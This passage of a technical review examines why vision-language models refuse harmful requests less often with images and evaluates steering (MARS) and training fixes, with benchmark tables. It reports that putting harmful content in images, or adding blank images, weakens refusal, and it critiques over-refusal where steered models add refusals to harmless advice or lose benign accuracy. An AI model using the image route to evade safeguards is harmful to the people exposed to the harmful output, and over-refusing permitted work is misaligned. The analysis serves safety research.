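D'Incà and colleagues also computed a separation score, the average cosine similarity with d for unsafe images minus the average for safe ones. It was close to zero in Gemma 3 and low in the other two models, and it rose after re-centring. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because re-centring subtracts the same vector from every activation. This can't change the difference between the two groups' average dot products with d, but it can change their cosines by removing a large component that all the activations share.

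In the earlier two-coordinate example with an orthogonal offset, the harmful and harmless image averages, (8, 5) and (8, 1), have cosines of 0.53 and 0.12 with the safety direction, a difference of 0.41. Re-centring moves the averages to (0, 2) and (0, −2) and raises the difference between their cosines to 2, even though the offset needed no correction. A rise in the separation score is therefore a sign that the shared component was long, but not that re-centring recovered hidden information about safety.

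### How MARS works

MARS steers at a single layer. For each activation h at that layer, it does the following:

1. **Re-centring.** It subtracts the average activation for 128 randomly coloured images, which gives the re-centred activation $h_c$.
2. **A one-sided gate.** It computes the score $h_c\cdot d$. If the score is negative, MARS leaves the activation alone.
3. **A strength rule.** If the score is positive, MARS measures the distance r from $h_c$ to the average refused text and to the average answered text, and uses the shorter distance to set the strength.

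The paper writes the last two steps as

$$s=\max(0,\;h_c\cdot d)\,d,\qquad h'=h+\frac{r}{\|s\|}\,s$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the length of s cancels the score, so whenever the gate is open, the formula reduces to h′ = h + rd. The score decides whether MARS steers but not how strongly.

Suppose that d is (0, 1), refused texts average (0, 2) and answered texts average (0, −2). An activation at (3, 1) is 3.2 from the refused average, so MARS raises its score from 1 to 4.2, about twice the refused texts' average score of 2. MARS moves an activation at (3, 0.01) slightly farther, by 3.6, but doesn't move one at (3, −0.01).

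D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r around the activation a "trust region", because smaller movements should keep the activation in a familiar range. But the formula always moves the activation to the edge of that sphere, and r includes differences unrelated to refusal, such as the 3 in the example. The steering strength therefore depends on how far an input lies from the texts in every respect, not on how harmful it appears.

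MARS applies the steering at every position in the prompt and at the first generated token, but not at later tokens. The first token largely determines whether the rest of the reply is a refusal.

The researchers choose the layer in advance, using another 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. They score each layer on how closely a direction computed from these new texts matches d, how accurately the texts can be classified as harmful or harmless by their nearest average, and how far the harmless ones lie on the answering side of the midpoint. They rescale each of the three scores to the same range across layers, add them, and pick the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26 across the five models they tested.

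### Refusal rates on images and video

The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, without and with MARS. The requests in ViSU are for captions, and those in the other benchmarks are questions about harmful content in an image or video.

| Model | ViSU, safe | ViSU, unsafe | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Video-SafetyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | 23.7 → 32.5 | – |
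| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 17.2 → 92.0 | 39.8 → 81.3 | 28.8 → 67.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 26.3 → 55.9 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 46.3 → 85.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 45.2 → 76.9 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

The paper gives two MARS results for Molmo2 on HADES (92.0% and 95.8%) and two on video (67.8% and 69.2%). The 67.8% is the plain average of the 13 category rates, and the other models' video figures are calculated the same way.

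MARS raised refusals of unsafe images in all five models, by 25 to 68 percentage points on ViSU, while refusals of safe images rose by at most 10 points. A disturbance that made the models refuse more often regardless of the image would not have produced this difference, so the direction taken from text carries some information about which images are unsafe.

D'Incà and colleagues replaced the harmful instructions in the HADES benchmark with a neutral question about the image. The models refused 77% to 97% of the original requests but only 17% to 65% of the neutral versions. MARS therefore mainly corrects failures where the text gives no sign of harm, which fits the evidence that newer models usually refuse explicitly harmful text even when it comes with a picture.

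Some forms of text-derived steering work better than others. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method that uses only text, raised refusals of unsafe ViSU images by no more than 4.4 points in any of the models. But on MM-SafetyBench, it made Qwen3.5 refuse 80.0% of requests, slightly more than MARS did.

Training on multimodal data didn't guarantee better results. With SASA, which trains a safety classifier on the model's activations, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe ViSU images but also 71.1% of safe ones. Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of the unsafe images with the same method.

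### How much re-centring contributes

D'Incà and colleagues also ran MARS without subtracting the average for coloured images. The table gives the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused.

| Model | Safe, not re-centred | Unsafe, not re-centred | Safe, re-centred | Unsafe, re-centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
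| InternVL 3.5 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Molmo2 provides the best evidence for this account. Without re-centring, it refused nearly every image, safe or unsafe, as one would expect if an offset along d kept the gate open. Re-centring removed most refusals of safe images but kept most refusals of unsafe ones. InternVL 3.5 shows a similar pattern.

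In the two Qwen models, re-centring reduced refusals of both harmless and unsafe images, but unsafe ones by more. The difference between the two rates fell from 83.1 to 76.3 points in Qwen3-VL and from 61.1 to 50.5 in Qwen3.5. Re-centring therefore acted mostly like a stricter threshold for refusal in these models. That can still be worthwhile, because most images that people submit are harmless.

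Gemma 3 fits the account least well, even though its plot shows the problem most clearly. Without re-centring, it refused only 4.0% of safe images. The earlier figure of 96.4% came from steering at layer 10 with a different formula, whereas MARS steers at layer 26. Re-centring also increased refusals of unsafe images, but removing a push towards refusal should reduce them.

The strength rule may explain this. MARS measures r from the re-centred activation, so skipping re-centring changes both when it steers and how strongly. Gemma 3 scored 26.6% on MMMU-Pro with re-centring and 17.2% without it, so steering without re-centring may have been strong enough to damage the model's replies in general.

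The average can be estimated from a few images. With 8 coloured images instead of 128, Molmo2 refused 4.4% of safe images and 63.7% of unsafe ones, and the other models' results barely changed. However, an activation at the last input token also reflects the text that comes with the image. The average may therefore partly reflect the wording of the request, and its effect on refusal may not come entirely from the visual input.

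#### The gate and the layer

Removing the gate changed refusal rates on ViSU by at most 0.4 points. Without it, MARS pushes activations with negative scores towards answering, which makes little difference when the model would have answered anyway. But accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points without the gate.

The choice of layer mattered much more. When D'Incà and colleagues steered at every layer, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe images, and InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 36.5% to 18.0%.

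Even after re-centring, how well a text direction transfers can depend heavily on which single layer is steered. Dropping the classification criterion led to a different layer in Molmo2, where steering made the model refuse only 12.3% of unsafe images instead of 68.1%. Dropping the criterion that compares directions led to a layer in InternVL 3.5 where the model refused 96.3% of unsafe images and 21.5% of safe ones.

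### Video

The video test comes from *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which pairs each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos with two questions, one openly harmful and one that looks harmless but refers to the video for the harmful part. Across 24 models, the harmless-looking questions produced harmful answers 67.2% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the openly harmful ones. D'Incà and colleagues give the benchmark's full size of 2,264 video-question pairs, but their category results suggest that they scored only the 1,132 harmless-looking questions.

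MARS raised refusals by 39 to 59 points in Molmo2, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. It used no video data, so the average it subtracted presumably came from still images. For these three models, that average was apparently close enough to work on video.

MARS worked much less well on InternVL 3.5, which refused 11.9% of the video requests with it and 4.7% without. D'Incà and colleagues emphasise that the rate rose by a factor of 2.5, in line with the other models, but InternVL 3.5 still failed to refuse 88% of the requests. The direction can make this model refuse, since MARS raised its refusal rate on HADES by 72 percentage points. Its video activations may lie lower along d than its image activations, which would mean the gate rarely opens, but the paper gives no figures for how often the gate opened.

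The paper also gives no refusal rate for harmless videos. This is a serious omission because, without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe images but also 99.2% of safe ones. The video results show that steering with a text direction can make models refuse requests with videos, but not that it does so selectively.

Some of the examples suggest over-refusal. In one, a user asks Qwen3-VL how to organise the activity shown on a sign that opposes a political candidate. Without steering, the model recommends checking local laws and permits. With MARS, it first declines to help with illegal or harmful activities and then explains how to hold a peaceful protest. The unsteered reply was already harmless, and the steered reply adds a refusal to similar advice.

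### Accuracy on harmless questions

D'Incà and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro. Four of the five models stayed within 0.1 points of their original scores on both benchmarks. Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro.

They describe this as modest over-refusal, but Qwen3.5 lost about a quarter of its score on one benchmark and almost a third on the other. AdaSteer slightly raised its accuracy on both. With MARS, Qwen3.5 had the lowest refusal rate on safe ViSU images, at 0.6%, so a model that still captions ordinary photographs may fail on other harmless tasks.

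It is unclear why accuracy on MMMU-Pro dropped. It stayed low without the re-centring (25.8%) and without the gate (23.6%). The average for coloured images may be a poor reference for long questions with diagrams, but steering at an unsuitable layer or too strongly could also lower accuracy.

### What the refusal rates measure

On ViSU, a model counts as safer when it declines to caption more unsafe images. But describing a violent photograph doesn't necessarily help anyone cause harm, and a content moderator or a blind user may need the description. The test shows whether steering responds to what is in the image, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model withholds dangerous help. HADES and the video benchmark test this more directly, because their questions are requests for instructions or other harmful content.

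ViSU's labels are also unreliable. The dataset pairs real photographs with generated images and labels all the generated ones unsafe. When Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) checked the generated images in *ShieldCLIP*, two automatic classifiers together flagged 70.8% as harmful, and GPT-4 flagged 83.3%. A perfect model would therefore not refuse all of them. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate of 78.5% may be closer to the right rate than it seems, though it could include refusals of harmless images.

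The pairs can also differ in more than safety. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) gives an example where the unsafe caption describes a theft from a cash register and its safe counterpart describes a snowboarder. Some of the difference in refusal rates could come from the scene or from the artificial look of generated images. This is less of a concern than it would be for a classifier trained on the images, because the researchers computed d from text and could not fit it to such differences.

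D'Incà and colleagues identified refusals by searching for 15 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Phrase matching works fairly well for detecting refusals. Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements on 90.0% of replies to text prompts, while a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for measuring over-refusal because it is easy to reproduce and other researchers have validated it against human labels.

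Phrase matching is much worse at deciding whether a reply is harmful. Liu and colleagues compared a keyword rule with human judgements and found that it missed only 0.7% of harmful replies but labelled 46.4% of safe replies as harmful. Many replies without a refusal phrase are safe, so a rise in the refusal rate may overstate the gain in safety.

The HADES results show this directly, because D'Incà and colleagues also had a safety classifier judge the replies. In InternVL 3.5, MARS raised the refusal rate by 71.6 points, to 88.3%, but the share of safe replies by only 17.2 points, from 62.6% to 79.8%. At least 8.5% of replies therefore counted as both refusals and unsafe. The classifier couldn't process images and received the benchmark's original harmful text instead, so some of these judgements may be wrong. In Gemma 3, by contrast, the share of safe replies rose by 44.7 points, slightly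 more than the refusal rate did.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) also found replies that mix refusing and answering. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, they studied questions that an image doesn't contain enough information to answer. After some kinds of fine-tuning, up to 33.2% of a model's replies contained both refusal language and an attempted answer. They point out that a higher refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a model has recognised why it should refuse.

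Suresh and colleagues also ran controls that the MARS experiments lack, comparing a refusal direction computed from image inputs with a random direction of the same length and with one computed after shuffling the labels. Their direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls, and none of the three models they tested refused any of 704 requests to describe an image. The effect was smaller than that of MARS, and the refusals concerned missing information rather than harm, but the controls make it clearer that the direction itself was responsible. The same comparison for MARS would help separate the effect of the information in d from the effect of steering strongly in any direction.

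### A model that rarely refuses text

MARS can strengthen a refusal direction only if the backbone has one. To test a weak case, D'Incà and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 13B, which refused only 33% of the harmful text instructions. The difference in means was therefore computed with just 33 refused prompts.

The low rate may partly reflect the phrase list. The same model rarely gave unsafe replies to harmful text questions in the study by Liu, Shang and colleagues, so it may often avoid harmful content without formally refusing. However, the two studies used different questions.

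Without steering, LLaVA-1.5 refused almost none of the requests in HADES or the unsafe images in ViSU. MARS raised its refusal rate by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on ViSU, and the model continued to accept safe images. It still refused fewer than half of the harmful inputs on each benchmark, but the increase shows that even a direction estimated from a few dozen text refusals can affect how a model responds to images.

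## Whether the encoder's gap causes the gap inside the language model

Contrastive training separates images from text in the encoder. There is little evidence that this separation causes the activation gap in the backbone, although the two gaps share a name. There is more evidence that the activation gap leads the backbone to answer requests it would have refused as text, but it is hard to separate the effect of the gap's size from that of how well a model understands images.

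### The features that reach the connector

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that attaching a pretrained encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP to a language model is still the dominant design. In this design, the encoder's gap can affect the language model only through the features that the connector receives.

When Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, its accuracy was 90.92% with patch features from before the last layer of CLIP's image encoder and 89.96% with features from after it. They suggest the last layer concentrates on global properties of the image at the expense of local detail.

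LLaVA-1.5 also uses the earlier features. The default feature layer in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation is −2, the second-to-last set of vectors. The default rule, which appears in the code of vLLM (a program for running language models), also drops the vector for the class token, an extra position that summarises the whole image. The other 576 vectors correspond to a 24 × 24 grid of patches.

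CLIP computes its image embedding by projecting only the class token from 1,024 dimensions into the 768-dimensional space shared with text (a LLaVA configuration on Hugging Face lists both sizes). LLaVA discards the class token, so it never computes that embedding, and it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

The size of the encoder gap can change without affecting LLaVA. Shifting CLIP's final embeddings, as Liang and colleagues did, would not change LLaVA's replies, because LLaVA takes its features from an earlier point in CLIP. Retraining only CLIP's text encoder would also change the gap without affecting LLaVA.

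Even if the connector did receive vectors with a constant offset g, training could cancel it. A linear connector with a bias b computes

$$W(z+g)+b=Wz+(Wg+b)$$

and training can set the term in brackets to any value by adjusting b.

Contrastive training could still contribute indirectly to the gap inside the language model. It shapes the patch vectors too, because they feed into the class token at the last layer. The conditions that widen the encoder gap, such as a low temperature or incomplete captions, might also produce patch features that are harder for a connector to translate. In that case, the gap inside the language model would come from the training, not from the encoder gap itself.

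### Gaps that do not follow the encoder

Images and text also separate in backbones whose encoders had no contrastive training, so a contrastive encoder is not necessary for a gap. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) connected a frozen Vicuna 7B to image, video and audio encoders that had never learned to match text, and trained only the connectors. The tokens for each modality occupied their own narrow cone inside the backbone. The non-text tokens also had larger norms and changed less from layer to layer. Models whose image tokens were trained to reconstruct pixels also separate inputs by modality.

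The gap can also vary widely when the encoder stays the same. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, introduced a measure of the distance between visual and text tokens inside the backbone. Write $\bar v_k$ and $\bar t_k$ for the average visual token and the average text token at layer k, and $V_k$ and $T_k$ for the covariance matrices of the two sets. The modality integration rate, or MIR, is

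$$\mathrm{MIR}=\log\sum_k\left[\|\bar v_k-\bar t_k\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(V_k+T_k-2(V_kT_k)^{1/2}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two clusters' averages, and the second compares the clusters' spread and shape. A higher MIR means a larger gap. Before computing MIR, Huang and colleagues remove outliers and scale both sets of tokens by the same factor, chosen so that text tokens have an average length of 1. This keeps the relative lengths, so MIR also rises when visual tokens are longer than text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens start out about 40 times as long as text tokens.

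The table shows how MIR changed in models built like LLaVA-1.5, with the same frozen CLIP encoder. The benchmark scores are averages after fine-tuning. The learning-rate and caption-length rows use different sets of benchmarks.

| What changed | MIR | Average benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, from 0.003 to 0.0003 | 3.575 → 2.808 | 58.7 → 60.0 |
| Average caption length, from 15.2 to 181.2 | 3.588 → 3.218 | 63.8 → 64.4 |
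| Backbone, from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B | 3.374 → 2.583 | – |
| Backbone, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B | 3.699 → 2.477 | – |

MIR is the logarithm of a summed distance, so the drop in MIR at the lower learning rate means that distance at least halved. The encoder gap was identical in every run, so it can't explain any of these differences.

Both studies measured distances between visual and text tokens, and the activation gap at the last input token need not follow them.

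### Where visual tokens come to use the backbone's features

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) examined how a backbone trained only on text processes visual tokens. They joined CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B through a single linear connector and kept both networks frozen, so any resemblance between visual tokens and text had to come from the connector or the backbone's existing layers.

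Venhoff and colleagues mainly used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned on text. Each direction, called a feature, has a short description of the text that activates it. At each layer, the researchers measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the visual tokens and how many features it needed. They also took the three strongest features for each of 1,000 images, after excluding very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the descriptions matched something in the image.

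All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly and the features rarely matched the image. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the connector's output doesn't fit the early layers, and that visual information uses the backbone's own features only in the middle to late layers. They did not test refusal, but this would fit the late refusal signal that Jiang and colleagues found for some image inputs, since a model that recognises a harmful object only at layer 18 has few layers left in which to form a refusal.

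The reconstruction error partly reflects vector length, because it is an absolute error and tends to be larger for longer vectors. Each autoencoder also covers only text activations from its own layer. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared visual tokens with text activations from several layers, taken from about three million captions. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words described the image patch or something related to it.

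In almost all of the nine tested combinations of three frozen backbones and three frozen encoders, 60% to 85% of visual tokens had a meaningful match at every layer, including the input. Visual tokens at the input most resembled text from the middle of the backbone, often layer 8 or 16. The connector's output is apparently closer to partly processed text than to raw word embeddings. This could explain why autoencoders for the early layers reconstructed the visual tokens badly even though the tokens already carried recognisable content.

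A visual token can have a meaningful nearest neighbour without lying close to text. Three of the six existing models that Krojer and colleagues also tested had much lower scores at some layers. In an update from November 2026, they traced the drops to a few text activations that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They then re-centred visual and text activations separately and rescaled each coordinate by its own spread. This removed the problem, and 50% to 80% of the tokens had meaningful matches across all layers. In these models, an offset and a difference in scale had hidden content in the visual tokens.

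### Models with larger gaps gave more harmful answers

Yang and colleagues directly tested the link between the gap and safety. They computed MIR for several open models and measured the unsafe rate, the share of replies that a separate classifier judged harmful. The requests were 750 harmful prompts from HADES, each paired with a related image from a web search. The unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR after pretraining, the earlier stage that trains the connector on captions. Because the two MIR values had a correlation of 0.93, Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in pretraining and persists.

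Few models stand behind these figures. The paper refers to five but names four: LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version fine-tuned with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights), ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. Its table of MIR values lists a different five:

| Model | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.69 | 2.707 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 2.69 | 2.802 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
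| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.475 | 2.53 |

The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 across five independent models runs from about −0.46 to 0.98. These models aren't independent, because each LLaVA pair shares one pretrained connector, so there are only three distinct values after pretraining.

The comparison also confounds the gap with backbone size. The two 13B models have smaller gaps than the 7B models, and larger backbones may refuse more reliably for other reasons. The four LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, so the encoder gap can't explain the correlation among them.

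### Reducing the gap during pretraining

A stronger test is to change the gap in one model. Yang and colleagues did this with ReGap, which adds a term to the captioning loss during pretraining. For an image with m visual tokens $v_a$ and a caption with n text tokens $t_b$, both taken at the backbone's input, the term is the average squared distance over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a,b}\|v_a-t_b\|^2$$

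A weight keeps this term about as large as the captioning loss. Only the connector changes in this stage, so the text tokens are fixed.

Yang and colleagues describe the effect as fine-grained matching of the two modalities. However, if $\bar t$ is the average text token of the caption, the term equals

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\|v_a-\bar t\|^2+\text{constant}$$

so it pulls every visual token in an image towards the same point. Only the captioning loss keeps the tokens different from one another. Because text tokens are so much shorter than visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, ReGap probably works largely by shortening the visual tokens.

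In the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, MIR after fine-tuning fell from 3.81 to 1.85. The next table gives the unsafe rates in per cent, including those for two other changes to the same model, MoCa and RobustCLIP. MoCa, a method from Huang and colleagues, learns to rescale and shift visual tokens at every layer. RobustCLIP is a replacement encoder trained to be less sensitive to small changes in the image. The FigStep benchmark puts the harmful request in an image of written text.

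| Test | Text-only Vicuna | LLaVA | ReGap | MoCa | RobustCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| HADES, perturbed images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 59.1 | 44.9 |
| HADES, web images | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
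| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 34.9 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 43.9 |

ReGap reduced LLaVA's average unsafe rate by 5.6 points, about 15% of the difference between LLaVA and the text-only model. It helped most on HADES and hardly at all on FigStep. It also reduced ShareGPT4V's average from 39.5% to 30.6% and MiniGPT-4's average on HADES from 54.4% to 30.1%, but MiniGPT-4 failed to give meaningful replies on the other benchmarks.

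MIR does not appear to largely determine safety. LLaVA with ReGap has a lower MIR than unmodified ShareGPT4V, whose MIR is 2.53, but its unsafe rate was higher on average (44.8% against 39.5%) and on the web images used for the correlation (52.0% against 47.2%). In tests by Huang and colleagues, MoCa lowered LLaVA-1.5's MIR only from 3.374 to 3.162, a much smaller change than ReGap's, yet it improved safety slightly more than ReGap on web images and did not improve safety on perturbed ones.

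The term worked much less well when Yang and colleagues applied it to the first three layers or the last layer of the backbone instead of the input. The unsafe rate on web images was then about 63%, compared with 52.0% for ReGap, and the rate on generated images was slightly higher than for unmodified LLaVA. They don't report MIR for these variants, so it is unclear whether the gap in deeper layers failed to close or closed without helping.

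ReGap slightly lowered eight of LLaVA's ten benchmark scores for general ability. The largest drop was from 58.2 to 55.6 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. Yang and colleagues report that the average fell from 49.6 to 48.5, but the ten scores they list average 47.1 before ReGap and 46.5 after.

### Text-guided alignment

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier training-time test in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, alcohol and blood, generated a caption for each, and asked models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful reply for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the images of guns. All three models tested had a similar drop.

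They converted last-token activations into word scores to find where refusal forms, much as Jiang and colleagues later did. They looked for the first layer at which the scores of words such as "sorry" rose more than any others. Blocking attention to the harmful words reduced refusals more around this layer than elsewhere.

At the same layers, the average image token and the average caption token had a lower cosine similarity than CLIP's embeddings of the same pair. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of poor alignment, but cosines from two different spaces aren't comparable. Their intervention is more useful evidence. They added the average caption activation to every image token, and the models refused many more images, especially when they added it at the layers where refusal forms. This gave the backbone the caption's content as well as moving the tokens towards text, so it doesn't show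 that the distance was the problem.

Their method, text-guided alignment (TGA), makes the correction during training. For each image, it uses a generated caption and a related text retrieved from a database. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the average image token and the average caption token at every layer, and adds a penalty when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is.

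The TGA model avoided a harmful reply for 21.2% of images on average across seven subjects, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same Mistral 7B backbone. The backbone alone did so for 33.8% of captions, so TGA recovered about 62% of the loss. The TGA model also matched or exceeded the general scores of a LLaVA-1.5 model that Xu and colleagues trained on the same backbone. For example, its accuracy on ScienceQA images was 71.7%, compared with 67.9% for the LLaVA-1.5 model.

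Several features of the experiment make it hard to credit the smaller gap:

- The TGA model receives the retrieved text when it answers, as well as during training. It still did better than LLaVA-1.5 without this text, but less well than with it.
- The database includes 5,000 harmful texts among about 1.16 million, so a retrieved text can state in words what the image shows.
- The fine-tuning stage trained all the model's parameters, so refusal itself could have changed along with the position of the image tokens.
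- LLaVA-1.6 had different training data.

### Is it the gap or image understanding?

A model that understands images better might both represent them more like text and recognise more of the harm in them. Huang and colleagues designed MIR to predict scores on image-understanding benchmarks, and Shukor and Cord found that models whose visual and text tokens were more similar performed better and described fewer objects that weren't there. The correlation that Yang and colleagues report could therefore arise even if the gap had no effect on refusal. The TGA results could have the same explanation, because understanding improved along with safety.

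ReGap separates safety from understanding better, since it made LLaVA safer while slightly worsening its understanding. But pulling all visual tokens towards one point may simply weaken the image's influence on the backbone. A model that is worse at reading text in images will also give fewer harmful answers when the harmful part of the question is written in the image.

Blank images also provide evidence that poor understanding can't be the whole explanation, since they contain nothing to misunderstand. In *TokenSwap*, adding white images to text questions changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, whereas a blank image greatly weakened refusal in LLaVA-1.5.

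Newer models also refuse less often when part of a request is moved into an image. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the refusal rate fell by 26.0% in GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1% in Gemini-3-Flash. When shown both versions of each unsafe request, the models judged that 97% and 98% of the pairs, respectively, had the same intent. The image versions therefore still conveyed the harm, although it is easier to recognise in a side-by-side comparison than while answering.

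### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the encoder gap and then measured refusal. Such an experiment would need several encoders that differ in gap size but are equally good at recognising images, each connected to the same backbone with the same connector design, data and learning rate. Shifting finished embeddings wouldn't work, for the reason given above. The encoders would have to be fine-tuned copies of one model, like those Mager and colleagues made by removing most of CLIP's gap without lowering its ImageNet accuracy.

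Krojer and colleagues came closest to testing this with their nine combinations of encoder and backbone, but their encoders differ in much more than the gap. One of them, DINOv2, was trained on images alone, so it has no text embeddings and no encoder gap to measure. Captions from models with DINOv2 scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP. Visual tokens were about as interpretable with DINOv2 as with the other two, a further sign that connectors can produce text-like tokens without contrastive training. Krojer and colleagues did not test refusal.

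Replacing LLaVA's encoder with RobustCLIP lowered the model's average unsafe rate by 6.5 points, so the choice of encoder can affect safety. Yang and colleagues did not measure RobustCLIP's modality gap or the resulting MIR, so the drop could equally come from the encoder's lower sensitivity to image details.

In the full experiment, researchers would compare how often each model refuses the same harmful text with no image, a blank image and a photograph, and check that all the models answer ordinary questions about images equally well. If refusal with images stayed the same across encoders, the encoder gap would be irrelevant to safety in these models. If refusal improved as the encoder gap shrank, researchers would still need to check whether the activation gap at the last input token had shrunk too. They could test the second link separately with a single encoder, by training connectors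 with different weights on ReGap's extra term and comparing the resulting models that do equally well on image understanding.

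## Whether images push activations towards refusal or away from it

Zou et al. found that images push the activations of requests towards the harmless side of a direction computed from text, which should make models refuse less. D'Incà et al. found that both safe and unsafe images project onto refusal, which should make models refuse more. These results seem to conflict, but they could both be correct because the two groups measured different quantities in different models.

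### What each study measured

The table compares their measurements with two others that also project the effect of an image onto a direction.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference point | Same request with a caption | Zero (raw score) | Same text without the image | Same text without the image |
| Direction | Harmful and harmless texts | Refused harmful and answered harmless texts | Refused and answered harmful requests with images | Refused and answered texts |
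| Request | Question that relies on the image | Request for a caption | Explicitly harmful text | Harmful prompts that the model refuses as text |
| Layer | All, with layer 15 plotted | All, with one plotted per model | All, with most detail on layer 19 | Early, middle and late |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5 | LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V, InternVL-Chat | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral |
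| Neutral image | Blank, compared with text | Random colours, subtracted | Pure noise, compared with text | Harmless image, compared with text |
| Reported movement | Towards harmless | Towards refusal | Towards answering | Towards answering |

The directions in the first two columns are computed in similar ways, despite their different labels. Both come from subtracting activations for harmless texts from those for harmful texts, or the reverse, though D'Incà and colleagues also dropped texts that got the wrong response. Dropping those texts changes the direction little in a model that refuses most harmful texts. The choice of direction is therefore unlikely to explain the opposite results, although the texts differed.

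The direction of the shift seems to depend on the reference point. All three studies that compared an image input with a text version found that activations moved away from refusal, while the one study that measured from zero found that they moved towards it. That study also used the newest models, so we can't tell from the table whether the reference point or the models explain the difference.

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues tested three layers in each of five models and found a positive cosine between the image-induced shift and their text direction in all 15 cases, with an average of 0.35. Subtracting the direction raised refusals in 13 cases and left them unchanged in two, so the direction evidently points towards answering. But they used only prompts that the model refused when given as text. The activations for such prompts already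 lie towards refusal, so a disturbance is more likely to move them away from refusal than further towards it.

### A positive score can still be a move away from refusal

A raw score along the refusal direction measures how far an activation extends from zero in that direction. Marshall and colleagues noted that, in text models, a score of zero doesn't mean that a behaviour is absent. Texts that the model answers can have positive scores, because all activations may share a large component along the direction.

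The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above about 8, and randomly coloured images score 5 on average.

| Request | Score as text | Score with image | Change | Score with image, re-centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 12 | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| Harmless | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

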